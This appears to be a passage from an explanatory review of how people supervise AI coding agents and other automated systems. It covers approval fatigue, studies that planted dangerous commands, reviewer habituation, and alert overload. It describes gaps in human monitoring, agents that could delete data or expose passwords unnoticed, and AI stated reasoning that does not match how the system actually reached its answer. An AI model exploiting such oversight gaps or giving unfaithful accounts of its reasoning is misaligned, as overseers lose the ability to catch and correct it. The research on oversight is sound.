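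Oddly, people with no view of the scene felt more aware than people who could see it. The vest signalled every approaching vehicle, so they didn't have to search for vehicles, but they had no way to notice anything else. Self-ratings can't reveal that gap in awareness. Wang and colleagues also had people supervise only one vehicle at a time and set no time limit for responses. The vest might reduce waiting when a person supervises several vehicles, because it leaves the eyes free, but it would also have to indicate which vehicle was in danger.

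### People overseeing AI agents

Supervisory control now includes AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, writes code and runs commands. *Running auto mode in production*, the AI company Anthropic's account of how customers use its coding agent, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions and checks them when necessary. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to check, the original formula gives a fan-out of three.

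The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces risk through monitoring and intervention. It separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system. The queueing problem is worst in real-time oversight, because developers doing systemic oversight can work from samples after the event.

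Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if it gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the power to do so. A person who has the power but no time to use it is in much the same position. Studies from 2026 provide some figures that help show whether this happens with AI agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests to take single actions but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure missed errors, the company had a research firm replace one request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per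 cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Only 6 testers caught a command that the check had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943, or 90 per cent. However, the comparison counts hits and not false alarms, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing human approval with its own product, but the fall in rejections over a session fits what happens with other rare signals and frequent prompts.

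*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the finished code does not replace checking actions, because an agent may delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Most developers reported a lighter workload with agents, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

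Some supervisors stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users may have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which can be a sensible use of attention if they notice the problems in time.

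### Do reviewers check less over time?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Among 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in their earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

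The median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay is mostly waiting time, so it is a poor measure of processing time. A reviewer might leave a change in the queue all day and then approve it in a minute.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people check less after many uneventful reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so we can't tell whether reviewers were complacent or were right to trust the agents more. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, would help to settle this.

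### When checking takes longer than the work

Queueing theory and signal detection theory apply to AI agents without much change, because requests for approval compete for one person's time and dangerous actions are rare signals among many harmless actions. Fan-out applies less well, because AI can produce work faster than a person can check it.

Suppose an agent takes 5 minutes to write a change that a developer needs 15 minutes to check. Fan-out is then 5 / 15 + 1, or about 1.3, so the developer can't keep up with two agents. An agent can start its next task before the developer has checked its last change, whereas a drone that needs instructions may circle until it gets them. Two such agents would produce 24 changes an hour while the developer checked 4, so the backlog would grow by 20 an hour. Later changes might also build on an error in an unchecked change.

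The developer could keep up by checking less. If a quick glance takes 1 minute, fan-out rises from 1.3 to 6, although the agents are no better. The formula gives the same result whether the developer checks faster or less carefully. A fan-out figure for AI agents therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of errors that the supervisor catches.

Neglect time is hard to define for the same reason. A supervisor can see on the map when a stuck drone misses its target, but faulty code may pass its tests and run for months before anyone notices. During that time, the system is performing below an acceptable standard, but the supervisor has no signal to respond to.

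AI-written work may also take more checking than a person's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The number of rounds only roughly indicates how much time they spent.

### Making checks faster or fewer

Software can help with the checking too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases about debts met a set of legal requirements. An AI assistant cut review time by 24 to 34 per cent, depending on the requirement, although the saving was not significant for two of them. It also reduced errors by 62 per cent for one requirement and by almost half for two others. This task suits an aid because each requirement is a specific question that a reviewer can settle from the documents. It is much harder to divide a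 broad question, such as whether a program is secure, into specific ones like these.

Another approach is to decide which outputs deserve a person's attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine crew member who monitors the vessel's computer network while doing other work. AI software explains each suspicious event step by step, but the explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Security teams on land face a similar problem. According to figures the paper cites, the average team receives 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and can't deal with 67 per cent of them.

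One proposal is adaptive automation that uses the submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, to estimate how busy a crew member is. When the load is high, the software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself and show the crew member only the riskiest step of an explanation. It would pass on more alerts when outside communications indicated that an attack was more likely. If the submarine could communicate, the software could also send difficult cases ashore.

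This avoids body sensors, but Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts. Their design could also encourage people to approve whatever the software passes on, so they propose logging every hidden alert and making people review some of them periodically. Reading the explanations may not be enough to catch errors, because an AI system's stated reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer.

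Designers can also limit what an agent can do. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Developers have more time to respond when an action can be reversed. If an agent deletes files that have a backup, the developer may have days to notice and restore them, but if it publishes a password, only a check before the action can prevent the harm.
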